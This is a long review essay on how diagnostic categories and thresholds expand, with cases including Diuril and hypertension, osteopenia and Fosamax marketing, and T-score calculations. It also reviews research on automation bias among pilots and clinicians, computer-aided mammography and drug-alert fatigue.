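In 1950, most physicians saw no need to treat high blood pressure. They thought the body raised its pressure to force blood through narrowed arteries. According to Tattersall, in *The history of hypertension*, they expected lowering the pressure to cause a stroke or uraemia, a build-up of waste in the blood when the kidneys fail. They also had no effective drug.

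Drugs for hypertension were available by 1957, but they could cause vomiting, a paralysed bowel, psychosis or lupus. In an editorial that year, which Tattersall quotes, *The Lancet* noted that many doctors wrote about people with hypertension as if they were a clear-cut group. Surveys had found no natural gap between normal and high pressures. The editorial urged doctors to be sure of their ground before giving such drugs to people without symptoms.

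Merck Sharp & Dohme launched Diuril in 1958, having developed it as a diuretic, a drug that makes the kidneys pass more salt and water. Pieters (2008), in *Jeremy A Greene, Prescribing by numbers*, notes that Diuril had no connection with hypertension until it left the company's laboratories. *Treatment of Essential Hypertension with Chlorothiazide (Diuril)* (Freis, Wanko and colleagues, 1958) reports giving the drug to ten hospital patients with high blood pressure. Systolic pressure, the upper figure in a reading, fell in all ten within two or three days, by an average of 18.7%, and rose again when they stopped taking the drug. A Merck Sharp & Dohme advertisement listed hypertension first among six uses, which also included heart failure and premenstrual tension.

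A tolerable pill changed the calculation behind the *Lancet* editorial. A dangerous treatment is justified only for people at high risk, but a doctor can justify giving a mild one to people at lower risk, and so has a reason to call lower blood pressures abnormal. According to *Releasing the Flood Waters* (Greene, 2005), an earlier article that draws on Merck's archives, marketers, physicians and public health advocates all had reasons to extend treatment to such people. *Book Review* (Bardes, 2008) calls Diuril the first medicine ever promoted to prevent disease in people without symptoms. Bardes adds that once acceptable pills existed for hypertension, diabetes and high cholesterol, the thresholds for treatment always moved to include more people.

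The first strong evidence that treatment helped came from severe cases. In 1967, the first part of a US Veterans Administration study showed a large benefit in men whose diastolic pressure, the lower figure in a reading, was 115 to 129. Evidence for men with lower pressures came in 1970, twelve years after Diuril's launch. The Veterans Administration Cooperative Study Group (1970), in *Effects of Treatment on Morbidity in Hypertension*, randomly assigned 380 men with diastolic pressures averaging 90 to 114 to blood pressure drugs or placebos. Treatment cut the estimated five-year risk of a serious event from 55% to 18%. At those rates, treating about three men for five years would prevent one event.

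The 1970 results support the main reply to Greene's argument, which is that a threshold can be a convention and still identify people at real risk. There is no natural break between a diastolic pressure of 89 and one of 90, but the men above the threshold had a great deal to gain from treatment.

Greene's argument holds in a more limited form. The study could not show where the line should be, and doctors continued to disagree about people just above it. *Drug Treatment of Mild Hypertension* (Geyman, 1982) described the treatment of mild cases as a continuing debate when about 24 million Americans had hypertension. National and international guidelines still differed on uncomplicated mild hypertension decades later, according to *Blood Pressure and the Benefits of Treatment* (Rothstein, 2023). The chapter also describes old disputes about blood pressure between doctors and life insurers.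 Insurers had a financial interest in predicting deaths and used blood pressure to do so well before Diuril. The drug therefore helped widen a category that others had already begun to use.

### Diabetes and cholesterol

Orinase, the first oral diabetes drug, reached the market in 1957. Bardes writes that when insulin was the only treatment, doctors defined diabetes by high blood sugar together with symptoms or physical signs. After Orinase, they began to diagnose and treat people who had only high blood sugar, and later added a category of pre-diabetes. Greene's chapter on this change is titled "Finding the Hidden Diabetic".

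The evidence for treating these people was weaker than the evidence for treating high blood pressure. In 1970 a US trial, the University Group Diabetes Program, reported more deaths from heart disease among patients who took Orinase than among those who took a placebo. Some diabetes specialists disputed the trial's methods. Even so, the trial showed that doctors could not assume that treating an abnormal number would help the patient.

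Mevacor, which Merck launched in 1987, was the first successful drug for lowering cholesterol, and again the number of people eligible for treatment grew. Later trials found that drugs of this type prevent heart attacks and deaths in people at high risk. But lowering cholesterol does not guarantee a benefit. Bardes cites early results from a 2008 trial in which another drug, Zetia, lowered cholesterol but did not appear to protect the arteries. A much larger trial found in 2015 that adding Zetia to standard treatment prevented some heart attacks and strokes, though the effect was small. The value of a diagnosis based on a number, such as high cholesterol, therefore depends on the drug and the patient's risk, and judging it requires trials that count illness and deaths as well as the number.

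### Administrators and the people they classify

The historian Charles Rosenberg explains why a category tends to last once doctors have adopted it. In *The Tyranny of Diagnosis* (2002), he argued that named diseases connect a patient's private experience to the institutions that run medicine. A hospital needs a diagnosis to organise care, an insurer needs one to pay, a researcher needs one to choose subjects, and a government needs one to count cases. Anna's visit could not be paid for without a code, even though nobody had yet worked out why she was tired.

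Rosenberg also recognised that diagnoses are indispensable. They give patients an explanation and access to treatment, and doctors could hardly compare results without shared names. If he is right, evidence alone may not be enough to remove a poor category, because many people who do not treat patients have come to rely on it.

People can learn how others have classified them and behave differently as a result. Experts may then have to revise the classification to fit the new behaviour. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this a looping effect. It doesn't occur with quarks, which don't change when physicists classify them.

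Hacking's best-known example is multiple personality, a diagnosis that American psychiatrists rarely made before the 1970s. In the essay *Making Up People* (2006), he recounts that the early patients typically had two or three personalities. Within a decade the average was 17, and experts had come to see large numbers as normal for the condition. He thought the diagnosis gave unhappy people a new way to understand and express their distress, and did not conclude that they were pretending.

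The philosopher Rachel Cooper replied in 2004 that such feedback does not stop a psychiatric category from being a natural kind, meaning a group whose members share a real nature. Looping seems more likely for some conditions than others. Someone who learns about depression may describe low mood differently on a questionnaire, but learning about kidney disease will not directly change a blood test.

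### Five ways to change a condition

These writers describe at least five processes, and each needs different evidence. An increase in diagnoses does not show which one occurred, because it could come from any of them or from better detection of people who were already ill.

| Process | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors notice what their tools measure | Diagnoses rise in clinics that adopt a tool but not in similar clinics without it | Similar clinics without the tool find the same conditions just as often |
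| Doctors name what they can treat | A category appears or widens after a drug arrives, without new evidence about risk | Doctors used the category before the drug, or new evidence about risk explains the change |
| Thresholds move to include people who gain nothing | Diagnoses rise, but the newly included people do no better with treatment | Randomised trials show that the newly included people benefit |
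| Forms and codes limit what clinicians record | The same patients get different diagnoses when the list of options changes | Open interviews and free-text notes lead to the same diagnoses as the form |
| Patients and clinicians adapt to the label | People who learn of a diagnosis change in ways that similar people who do not learn of it do not | Both groups behave alike and have the same symptoms |

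The effect of measurement on attention is the easiest to accept, and often the least worrying. The kidney algorithm identified many patients whose laboratory results showed disease that clinicians had not recorded. But attention to one thing can take time from another. *Algorithmic emergence* (Emah and Bennett, 2025) argues that developers apply AI to the parts of medicine that computers can process, and that health services then invest more in those parts, while details of a patient's life that are hard to express as data receive less weight. The paper is a conceptual analysis of the UK health system and does not measure how much attention has moved.

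The history of Diuril only partly supports the idea that doctors name what they can treat, since high blood pressure had a name before it had a good drug. Bardes gives other examples of conditions and drugs whose histories ran in parallel, such as osteoporosis and Fosamax, and erectile dysfunction and Viagra. These parallels do not show which came first. A company may promote a condition to sell a drug, or develop a drug because many people already have the condition. Sometimes the commercial motive is explicit. The French drug bulletin Prescrire describes a 2003 article, "The art of branding a condition", in which the American marketing expert Vince Parry discussed ways to expand the market for drugs. The evidence is stronger still when a company pays for the alert that suggests its drug. But a patient may also have kept quiet about a problem because no doctor could help, in which case a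 new treatment reveals an existing need.

Lower thresholds necessarily produce more diagnoses, so the dispute is about who benefits. In the 1970 veterans' trial, treatment removed about two-thirds of the risk, and doctors had to treat about three people to prevent one event. If treatment removed the same proportion of risk for people whose five-year risk was only 3%, their risk would fall to 1%, and doctors would have to treat 50 people to prevent one event. The other 49 would take the drug without that benefit, and any side effects would matter much more.

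Tikkinen, Halme and colleagues (2025) write in *The Impact of Definitions of Disease on Overdiagnosis* that wider disease criteria can reduce underdiagnosis and bring appropriate care to more people, but often risk overdiagnosis and treatment of little value. They also note that the World Health Organization has defined health but has never defined disease. Committees that set thresholds for blood pressure or osteopenia (a mild loss of bone density) therefore have no general definition to use when deciding how much risk should count as disease.

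The forms in electronic records can limit what clinicians record. In *On Distribution, Drift and the Electronic Medical Record*, Berg (1997) describes a Dutch intensive care unit where nurses and doctors had to choose a patient's heart rhythm from a list of about eight options and could enter only numbers for blood pressure. The urine container also simplified what it measured, with marks every 2 millilitres for small amounts and every 10 to 50 for larger ones. Berg and Bowker (1996) go further in *The Multiple Bodies of the Medical Record* and argue that the record helps to produce the patient's body that doctors work on.

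The weaker claim is more convincing because staff could add remarks to any entry. A doctor who saw a rhythm that was not on the list could still describe it. But a researcher who later counts rhythms by the listed options will miss the remark, and so will a program that learns from those options.

There is some direct evidence that people change after receiving a label. Brian Haynes, David Sackett and colleagues (1978) screened Canadian steelworkers for high blood pressure and tracked their absence from work. It rose by 80% among those the programme identified as hypertensive, compared with 9% across the whole workforce. Learning of the condition was one of the main factors associated with the increase. High blood pressure seldom causes symptoms, so the disease is an unlikely explanation. But the researchers did not choose at random whom to tell, so there is some doubt about how much of the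 increase the label caused.

Clinicians also adapt to the tools. Willems describes Berg's observation that staff entering data often anticipated how the tool would use it. If they expected trouble later in the patient's treatment, they set the tool aside, adjusted the data slightly or relaxed a criterion. This can protect a patient from a bad rule, but it also means the records partly reflect the result staff wanted. A researcher who later uses those records to test the rule may not know this.

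### AI and the idea of a fixed disease

Rohlfsen and Parsons (2025), in *The poverty of diagnostic essentialism*, argue that AI could change the idea of diagnosis. Doctors have traditionally assumed that each disease has an essence to discover, a view that Rohlfsen and Parsons call essentialism. They think AI is encouraging a move to nominalism, in which a diagnosis is a name for a pattern in the data and can change as the data do. A diagnosis would then be a provisional point in a patient's history instead of a final answer. They say this change would be revolutionary if it happened.

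In 2018, Emma Ahlqvist and colleagues used six measurements to sort Swedish adults newly diagnosed with diabetes into five groups, which differed in their risk of complications such as kidney disease. The groups may help doctors choose treatment better than the single label "type 2 diabetes" does. But the researchers chose the six measurements, and every patient had already met the existing definition of diabetes, so a new classification can keep the boundaries of the old one.

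Much current medical AI stays even closer to existing categories. Ferber and colleagues scored MIRA by whether it matched the diagnosis in the patient's hospital record, and language models learn from text that doctors wrote using the established names. Such systems could make existing categories harder to change by applying them quickly and consistently to very many patients. Even a doctor who accepted the nominalist view would have to decide which patients to treat and give the insurer a diagnostic code.

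## The case that clinicians defer too much

Critics of automation argue that clinicians often accept a tool's output, including badly chosen thresholds and categories, even when they could easily find evidence that it is wrong. The argument comes from aviation, where airlines and regulators had automated more of the cockpit because human error caused many accidents. In the 1990s, psychologists working with NASA asked whether automation was causing new errors.

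### The false engine fire

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, describe an experiment in which professional pilots flew a simulator with computerised displays. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) recounts similar simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, during which the display falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Almost all of them shut down an engine anyway, although pilots said on a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

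A large jet can fly with one engine shut down, so a pilot who doubted the message might still have thought it safer to act. Researchers also needed a group doing the same task without automation to find out whether automation itself makes people less watchful.

Skitka, in *Automation*, compares students who had an automated aid with students who did not. All 80 used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and several gauges, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. For half the students, the aid announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka told this group that the gauges and map were always right but the aid sometimes made mistakes. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

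| Type of event | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| Aid gives the right instruction (88 events) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid gives no prompt (6 events) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gives a wrong instruction (6 events) | 2.1 | 6.0 (inferred from the total) |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved overall performance by five events in 100, even though students who had it did far worse whenever it failed. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions. The students didn't think the aid was infallible, and on average they guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%.

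Skitka also compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs and found that the pairs made about as many errors. Neither adding the word "Verify" to each instruction nor telling students that they must check made a difference. Students who learned about automation bias beforehand followed fewer wrong instructions (2.6 out of six, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training), but they missed just as many unannounced events.

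### Wrong advice in medicine

Medical researchers had meanwhile found similar errors, often in studies designed to answer other questions. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed 74 studies from several fields, including 30 on healthcare and 26 on aviation.

*Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012) gives the calculations behind the review's main estimate. Goddard pooled four healthcare experiments that compared people who received wrong computer advice with people who did the same task without it. Those who received the wrong advice made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) for those without it. After weighting the studies, she estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%, with a margin of error from 11% to 44%. It added about 12 wrong decisions per 100 cases, so most of the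 wrong decisions would probably have happened without the advice.

Three of the four experiments used heart tracings. In the fourth, nurses checked handwritten or computer-generated drug orders for errors, which is not quite the same as receiving advice. The estimate therefore mostly describes how doctors read heart tracings when the printed interpretation is wrong.

Goddard also found four studies that recorded clinicians' answers before and after they consulted a tool. Clinicians switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of all cases. These figures look small partly because many of the first answers were wrong. In one of the studies, the system raised the share of right answers from 29% to 50%, but clinicians abandoned a right answer in 7% of cases, or about a quarter of those they had originally got right.

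### Why clinicians accept wrong advice

One proposed cause of excessive deference is that people stop looking at the raw data, such as gauges or a heart tracing, when a tool seems to be monitoring it for them. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) tested this fairly directly by analysing the behaviour of the 120 medical students in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. Each scenario included one drug that was dangerous for the patient, and students could look it up in a reference built into the software. They did so in 47% of scenarios without decision support, but in only 15% when the software was checking prescriptions and failed to flag that drug. Among those who did not look it up when the software failed to flag it, 83% missed the error.

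Of the students who opened the right reference page when the software had failed to warn them, 46% still missed the error. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, distinguish between people who check too little, people who see contrary evidence but discount it, and people who look at the evidence without taking it in. But 35% of the students who opened the right page without any decision support also missed the error, so some students may not have understood what they read. The students also chose whether to look, and the more careful or knowledgeable ones may have been more likely to do so.

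Checking also takes time, and saving time is often the reason for buying a tool. If lack of time were the main reason people follow wrong advice, they should follow it more often when there is more to check. But in the prescribing experiment, students were no more likely to follow wrong advice when they had eight drugs to prescribe instead of three, or when the researchers interrupted them. Lyell and colleagues also cite their earlier finding that students who missed errors had a lower mental workload than students who caught them, though this may only mean that checking is hard work. The students had no deadline and no patients waiting. Goddard planned to test family doctors with and without time pressure, but dropped the comparison because too few took part.

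Clinicians may also treat the tool as an authority. Goddard cites a study in which physicians were more likely to accept a tool's advice when they were less confident in their own diagnosis. In another, clinicians followed wrong advice more often when the screen displayed it prominently. Skitka's students made more errors if they believed the aid improved their accuracy, though some may have believed this because they had been following it. Language models could strengthen the effect by giving wrong answers in fluent, confident prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* raised this possibility but found no study that tested it directly.

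The least tested explanation is that disagreeing carries a professional risk. A doctor who overrules a correct tool leaves a record of the mistake, while one who follows a wrong tool can say she relied on accepted equipment. Goddard found two studies in which holding people accountable for their decisions reduced excessive reliance. Mosier and colleagues' attempts to make pilots accountable had no effect, but pilots who felt accountable made fewer errors. These experiments concern responsibility for being right, not fear of punishment for disagreeing. AMA delegates voted to seek legal protection for doctors who reject AI advice, which suggests that some physicians worry about liability but doesn't show that the worry changes their diagnoses.

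### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Breast screening was the first large test of these concerns in ordinary medical practice. A radiologist using computer-aided detection (CAD) is supposed to read the mammogram without the software's help first, then look at the areas it has marked and reconsider. Supporters expected CAD to reveal cancers that a tired or hurried reader had overlooked. It also seemed unlikely to cause missed cancers if used as intended, because radiologists would not dismiss an area they had found suspicious just because the software left it unmarked.

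*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) describes how computer-aided detection (CAD) spread in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration approved CAD in 1998, and in 2002 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began paying more for mammograms read with it. Use then grew rapidly, despite little evidence that it improved accuracy. By 2008, radiologists were using CAD for about three-quarters of the screening mammograms that Medicare covered.

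*Influence of computer-aided detection on performance of screening mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007) was the first large study of the effects of computer-aided detection (CAD). It covered 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 sites, according to NEJM Clinician. Seven sites introduced CAD during the study, and their specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, so false alarms rose from 98 to 128 for every 1,000 women without cancer. Biopsies increased by nearly 20%, according to MDedge's *Computer-aided detection cut mammogram accuracy*. Sensitivity rose slightly, but the increase could have been due to chance, and most of it came from carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread into surrounding tissue. Many such growths would never have harmed the patient, so finding more of them may increase overdiagnosis.

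The study covered 1998 to 2002, when CAD was new to most radiologists and mammograms were mainly on film, so defenders of CAD could question whether the results apply to later practice. Lehman and colleagues compared later, digital mammograms, 495,818 read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, and found no difference in sensitivity or specificity, according to The ASCO Post's *Study Finds No Improvement in Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography*. The only increase was again in carcinoma in situ. The 271 radiologists worked at 66 facilities, according to Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015), so a few poor readers are unlikely to explain the result.

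Radiologists who read some mammograms with computer-aided detection (CAD) and others without it had lower sensitivity with CAD. They may have treated unmarked areas as safe, which would be an omission error. In a commentary adapted by The Hospitalist as *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, Joshua Fenton called for Medicare to stop paying for the software.

These studies are better evidence that CAD failed to help than that radiologists deferred to it. The additional false alarms in the 2007 study suggest that radiologists acted on wrong marks. The unchanged accuracy in the 2015 study could mean that deferring helped with some images and hurt with others, or that most radiologists ignored the marks. Neither study assigned CAD at random, so the sites and patients may also have differed in other ways.

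A British randomised trial had more favourable results. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* concludes that one reader with CAD could be an alternative to two readers, the usual practice in Britain. The single reader with CAD found almost as many cancers as the pair and recalled slightly more women for further tests. This is compatible with the American results, because CAD could be nearly as useful as a second radiologist in a well-run trial and still add nothing in clinics where radiologists use it differently.

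### Alert fatigue

Clinicians reject most of the advice they get from another common tool, the drug-safety alert. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed 17 papers in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006) and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts.

One reason clinicians override alerts is alert fatigue, in which people who see many unhelpful warnings pay less attention to all of them. But a high override rate does not prove that clinicians are careless, because the software may warn about an interaction the doctor already knows about and is monitoring, or a drug the patient has taken safely for years. Van der Sijs and colleagues concluded that overriding an alert may often be justified. The harm comes when a doctor dismisses an important warning along with the others.

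The same problem can affect AI. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a program in Copenhagen that analysed emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. On recorded calls, it had identified more cases than human dispatchers, and faster. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts during live calls did not recognise significantly more cardiac arrests. Hildt suggests that the dispatchers may not have trusted a program that could not explain its alerts, or may have worried about sending ambulances to false alarms. No study has established the reason. The program and the dispatchers also tended to miss the same patients, which limited the room for improvement.

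Ignoring alerts and trusting a tool too much can both come from habits that usually work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 of every 100 drug alerts are irrelevant. A doctor who overrides all 100 will be right 95 times but will ignore five real dangers. Suppose also that an image-reading tool is correct about 99 of every 100 scans. A doctor who always accepts its reading will be right 99 times but will never catch the error. If a proper check takes three minutes, the doctor would have to spend five hours checking all 100 scans to be sure of finding it.

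Both effects have some experimental support. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots responded to fewer warnings as false alarms became more common, and they performed better on their main flying task. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are least likely to catch a tool's errors when it has generally been reliable and they are handling several tasks near the end of a shift.

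The same tool can lead clinicians to defer too much and too little, because they may respond differently to an alert than to its absence. When a condition is rare, most of the alerts that a clinician doubts are false, while the tool is nearly always right when it gives no alert. A clinician who learns from experience will come to doubt the alerts and trust their absence. She may then dismiss a correct alert about one patient and overlook another whom the tool has missed. Making clinicians more sceptical of the tool in general could correct the second mistake but make the first more likely.

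### The clinician's final say

Developers and regulators often rely on clinicians to catch a tool's mistakes. A US law passed in 2016 exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Research on automation bias suggests that clinicians may not do so even when they can. The students in the prescribing experiment could open the correct information with one click and had been told to check it.

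In *Automation Bias and Assistive AI*, a 2023 *JAMA* editorial, Rohan Khera, Melissa Simon and Joseph Ross warn that AI intended only to assist clinicians can still harm patients if clinicians follow its mistakes. Leaving the final decision to a doctor therefore does not make a tool safe. A developer would also need evidence of what doctors do when the tool is wrong, which testing the software alone cannot provide.

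Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) argue that some products sold as decision support really make the decision. If a clinician cannot assess the reasons for a recommendation in the time available, she can only accept or reject it, and pressure to see more patients encourages her to accept. The hospital may then hold her responsible for a judgement she had no practical way to make.

This argument leaves open what should replace the present arrangement. Emanuel and his co-authors also think that doctors are poor checkers, and conclude that a sufficiently accurate AI should work without them. Janhonen and colleagues want a human involved at every stage of care, which is hard to reconcile with their own account of how easily people become complacent. Their best example supports a narrower role for clinicians, which is to correct the algorithm when they have information it lacks. An algorithm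 might recommend sending home a patient who can barely walk, with no record that the patient lives up several flights of stairs. A nurse who knows about the stairs can correct that recommendation without understanding how the algorithm works.

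## Whether thresholds and scores find disease or enlarge it

A nurse who knows a patient's circumstances can correct a single recommendation, but checking at the bedside can't correct a badly placed threshold. A scanner may measure a woman's bones accurately and apply its rule exactly when it classifies them as abnormally thin. Whether she has a disease still depends on who wrote the rule and on what happens to people on either side of the line. Bone density scans, the PHQ-9 and the equations for kidney function and heart risk are useful examples because researchers have counted how many people change category when the rule changes.

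### From a bone scan to a T-score

Osteoporosis makes bones thin, porous and easy to break. Hip fractures do the most harm. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) reports in *Osteoporosis to Prevent Fractures* (2025) that only 40% to 60% of people who break a hip regain their earlier mobility. Doctors used to diagnose the disease after a bone had broken, but scanners now let them look for it beforehand.

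The standard scan is dual-energy X-ray absorptiometry (DXA), which passes X-rays of two energies through the hip or spine. Bone and soft tissue absorb the two energies differently, so the software can subtract the soft tissue and calculate how much mineral the bone contains. It then divides that amount by the area of the image to get a density in grams per square centimetre. Kanis (2007), in *Assessment of osteoporosis at the primary health care level*, notes that this is not a true density, because the image is flat and a large bone looks denser than a small one made of the same material.

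Different makers' machines also give different readings for the same bone, so the report converts the density into a T-score:

T = (patient's density − young adult mean) / young adult standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people vary, and about two-thirds of healthy young women lie within one standard deviation of their average. If the young adult mean is 0.85 and the standard deviation is 0.11 (invented but realistic figures), a woman with a density of 0.63 has a T-score of (0.63 − 0.85) / 0.11, or −2.0.

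Under the World Health Organization's (WHO) 1994 cut-offs, a T-score of −1 or higher is normal, −2.5 or lower is osteoporosis, and anything in between is osteopenia. The woman in the example therefore has osteopenia. Because the comparison is always with young women, ordinary age-related bone loss counts towards the diagnosis.

### The meeting in Rome

The cut-offs came from a WHO meeting of osteoporosis experts in Rome in 1992. NPR's *How A Bone Disease Grew To Fit The Prescription* quotes Anna Tosteson, a Dartmouth professor who was there. She recalled that the experts argued for two or three days before they accepted that the line "has to be drawn somewhere" and somebody drew it on a graph. They then needed a word for women just above the line, and adopted "osteopenia", which radiologists already used for bones that look faint on an X-ray. Tosteson and the meeting's chairman, John Kanis,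 told NPR that they meant the category for researchers and never expected doctors to treat it.

The published reasoning for the cut-off is less haphazard than the discussion Tosteson remembers. Watts (2006), in *What is osteopenia, and what should be done about it?*, explains that a T-score cut-off of −2.5 labels about 30% of postmenopausal women as having osteoporosis when doctors scan the spine, hip and forearm. That is close to the share of women who will break one of those bones in their lifetime. But the two groups are mostly different women. Watts and the USPSTF both point out that most fragility fractures happen to people with T-scores above −2.5. Kanis (1997), in *Diagnosis of Osteoporosis*, conceded that osteoporosis, unlike leukaemia, has no absolute criterion that separates people with the disease from people without it.

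Two large drug companies and a drug-company foundation sponsored the conference, according to The Seattle Times' *Disease expands through marriage of marketing and machines* (2005). Leo Lutwak, a scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), argued there against creating osteopenia because he feared that doctors would use it to justify prescribing new bone drugs. The sponsors may not have got everything they wanted, since the WHO's 1994 recommendations called the argument for treating or screening all women "poor", according to a timeline in The Seattle Times.

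The order of events also differs from Greene's account of Diuril. Osteopenia was already a category when Fosamax, the drug most closely tied to it, reached the market in 1995. Merck only had to persuade doctors to look for the condition and treat it.

### How many women fall below the line

By definition, some healthy young women have osteopenia. On a normal curve, 15.9% of people fall more than one standard deviation below the average and 0.6% fall more than 2.5 below it, so about 15% of healthy young women have bone density in the osteopenia range.

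Now suppose that a group's average density has dropped by one standard deviation with age. The band from −1 to −2.5 then runs from the group's average to 1.5 standard deviations below it and includes 43% of the women. Another 7% fall below −2.5 and have osteoporosis, so half the group has one label or the other. If a committee moved the lower cut-off from −2.5 to −2.0, the share with osteoporosis would rise from 7% to 16%, an extra 92 women in every 1,000, without any change in their bones.

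In Swedish measurements given in Kanis's 2007 report, 35.5% of women have osteopenia at 50 and 44.8% at 55. The WHO group had expected about 16% at 50 because it assumed that women keep their full bone density until menopause, but bone loss at the hip starts years earlier. The label can also mislead about risk. A 70-year-old woman with a T-score of −1, at the edge of osteopenia, has about 0.3 times the average hip fracture risk for her age. The report says that osteopenia should not be considered a disease category.

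The number of diagnoses also depends on where doctors scan. The average T-score of 60-year-old white women ranges from −0.7 with one heel device to −2.5 with a CT scan of the spine, so the same typical woman could be classed as normal or osteoporotic. Some specialists scan both hip and spine and use the lower score. Kanis calculates that if 10% of a population has osteoporosis by a hip scan, adding the spine raises the figure to 15.3%. Adding the spine hardly improves the prediction of fractures. Each standard deviation of lost density multiplies the risk of an osteoporotic fracture by 1.51 when doctors use the hip alone and by 1.55 when they use the lower score.

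### Fosamax and the scanning machines

When Merck launched Fosamax, few women had a diagnosis that would lead to a prescription. A scan cost $200 to $300, and most women lived far from a machine. Merck hired a consultant, Jeremy Allen, who persuaded the company to set up a nonprofit, the Bone Measurement Institute, in 1995. Six respected osteoporosis researchers sat on its board, and Allen was its only employee. He told NPR that he considered osteoporosis a public health crisis and was proud of the work.

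Allen planned to put small, cheap scanners for the wrist, heel or finger into ordinary doctors' offices. Merck paid manufacturers to develop them, helped them through FDA approval and offered doctors leases. In 1997 the institute and several other groups, some of them also funded by Merck, successfully lobbied for a law that made Medicare cover bone scans. That year the FDA also cleared a lower dose of Fosamax intended for women with osteopenia.

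The United States had 750 bone-measuring devices in 1995 and between 8,000 and 10,000 in 1999, according to Merck's count, reported in The Seattle Times. Medicare claims for scans rose from 77,000 in 1994 to more than 1.5 million a year by 1999, according to NPR.

Steven Cummings, a bone researcher in San Francisco, thought the printed report was the decisive step. Most of the new bone-density machines showed a patient's result on a chart with green for normal, yellow for osteopenia and red for osteoporosis. Like the asterisk beside a laboratory result, the colours implied that some measurements called for action. Cummings said clinicians who saw the word "osteopenia" took it for a disease and wanted to know what to do about it. Katie Benghauser, a fit woman whom NPR interviewed, was diagnosed with osteopenia at 54, took Fosamax and began to worry about breaking a bone whenever she tripped.

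These figures are strong evidence that Merck changed how often doctors measured bone density, but weaker evidence that it enlarged the disease. Medicare mainly covers people aged 65 and over, and the USPSTF now recommends scanning every woman in that age group. Some of the extra claims were for scans that patients would previously have paid for themselves. The more doubtful prescriptions went to healthy women in their fifties, but the journalists' evidence about them comes from interviews, and they give no national count. Merck did market to younger women. In 1997 the FDA told the company to stop implying in its advertisements that all women develop osteoporosis at menopause.

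Merck's lawyer, Paul Strain, replied that helping develop a diagnostic test is a normal part of launching a drug, and that low density clearly goes with a higher risk of fracture. Richard Mazess, who founded the scanner company Lunar, objected that a heel or wrist scan says too little about the hip and spine. The data in Kanis's 2007 report partly support both men. A one standard deviation decrease in density at the wrist raises the risk of hip fracture 1.8-fold, so a wrist scan is informative, but the same decrease at the hip raises it 2.6-fold.

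By 1999, experts at an FDA hearing agreed that doctors needed something better than the T-score and that some women were taking drugs they did not need. The institute's director admitted that the T-score was not ideal but argued that too many processes already relied on it. His argument is broadly consistent with Rosenberg's account of diagnostic categories.

### Whether treatment prevents fractures

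The evidence for the −2.5 threshold comes from trials. In *Effect of Alendronate on Risk of Fracture in Women With Low Bone Density*, Cummings, Black and colleagues (1998) randomly assigned 4,432 women with low bone density and no spinal fracture to alendronate (the active ingredient of Fosamax) or a placebo for about four years. Several of the researchers worked for Merck. Among women with T-scores of −2.5 or lower, the drug cut fractures diagnosed by a doctor by 36%, and treating 15 women prevented a fracture in one of them. Among women above −2.5, it did not reduce these fractures. Yet it raised hip density by nearly the same amount in every group, so for many women it improved the measurement without preventing these fractures.

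The trial also shows how much a T-score depends on the comparison group. The researchers set an entry density that was two standard deviations below the young adult mean, according to the scanner's manufacturer. The same density was only 1.6 standard deviations below the mean in a later national survey, which measured young women's bones more reliably. About a third of the participants therefore had denser bones, relative to young women, than the researchers had intended.

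Later evidence gives more support to treating osteopenia. In a reanalysis of 3,737 women from the alendronate research with T-scores between −1.6 and −2.5, the drug reduced the number of spinal fractures diagnosed by doctors, according to NEJM Clinician. Ian Reid and colleagues gave 2,000 women aged 65 or older with osteopenia four infusions of another drug, zoledronate, or a placebo over six years, Physician's Weekly reports. The placebo group had 227 fractures and the zoledronate group 131, according to MDedge, or about one fewer for every ten women treated.

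A 2025 trial tested zoledronate in 1,054 women aged 50 to 60 who did not have osteoporosis. Ebell (2025) summarises the ten-year results in *Zoledronate Given Twice 5 Years Apart to Women With Normal Bone Density*. Spinal fractures occurred in 11.1% of women on placebo, 6.6% of those given one infusion and 6.3% of those given two. The trial was government-funded, and none of the women had the rare jaw or thigh-bone damage linked to these drugs.

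These results count against the claim that osteopenia is a harmless state that marketing turned into a disease. But a T-score cutoff of −1 evidently does not separate women who can benefit from treatment from those who cannot. The women in the 2025 trial benefited too, and their average T-scores were about −0.4 to −0.5, which is normal. The zoledronate trials came two decades or more after Merck launched Fosamax, and they tested a different drug. The reanalysis did examine Fosamax, but in women aged 55 to 80 at the low end of the osteopenia range. Doctors who gave Fosamax to healthy women of 50 in the 1990s had none of this evidence.

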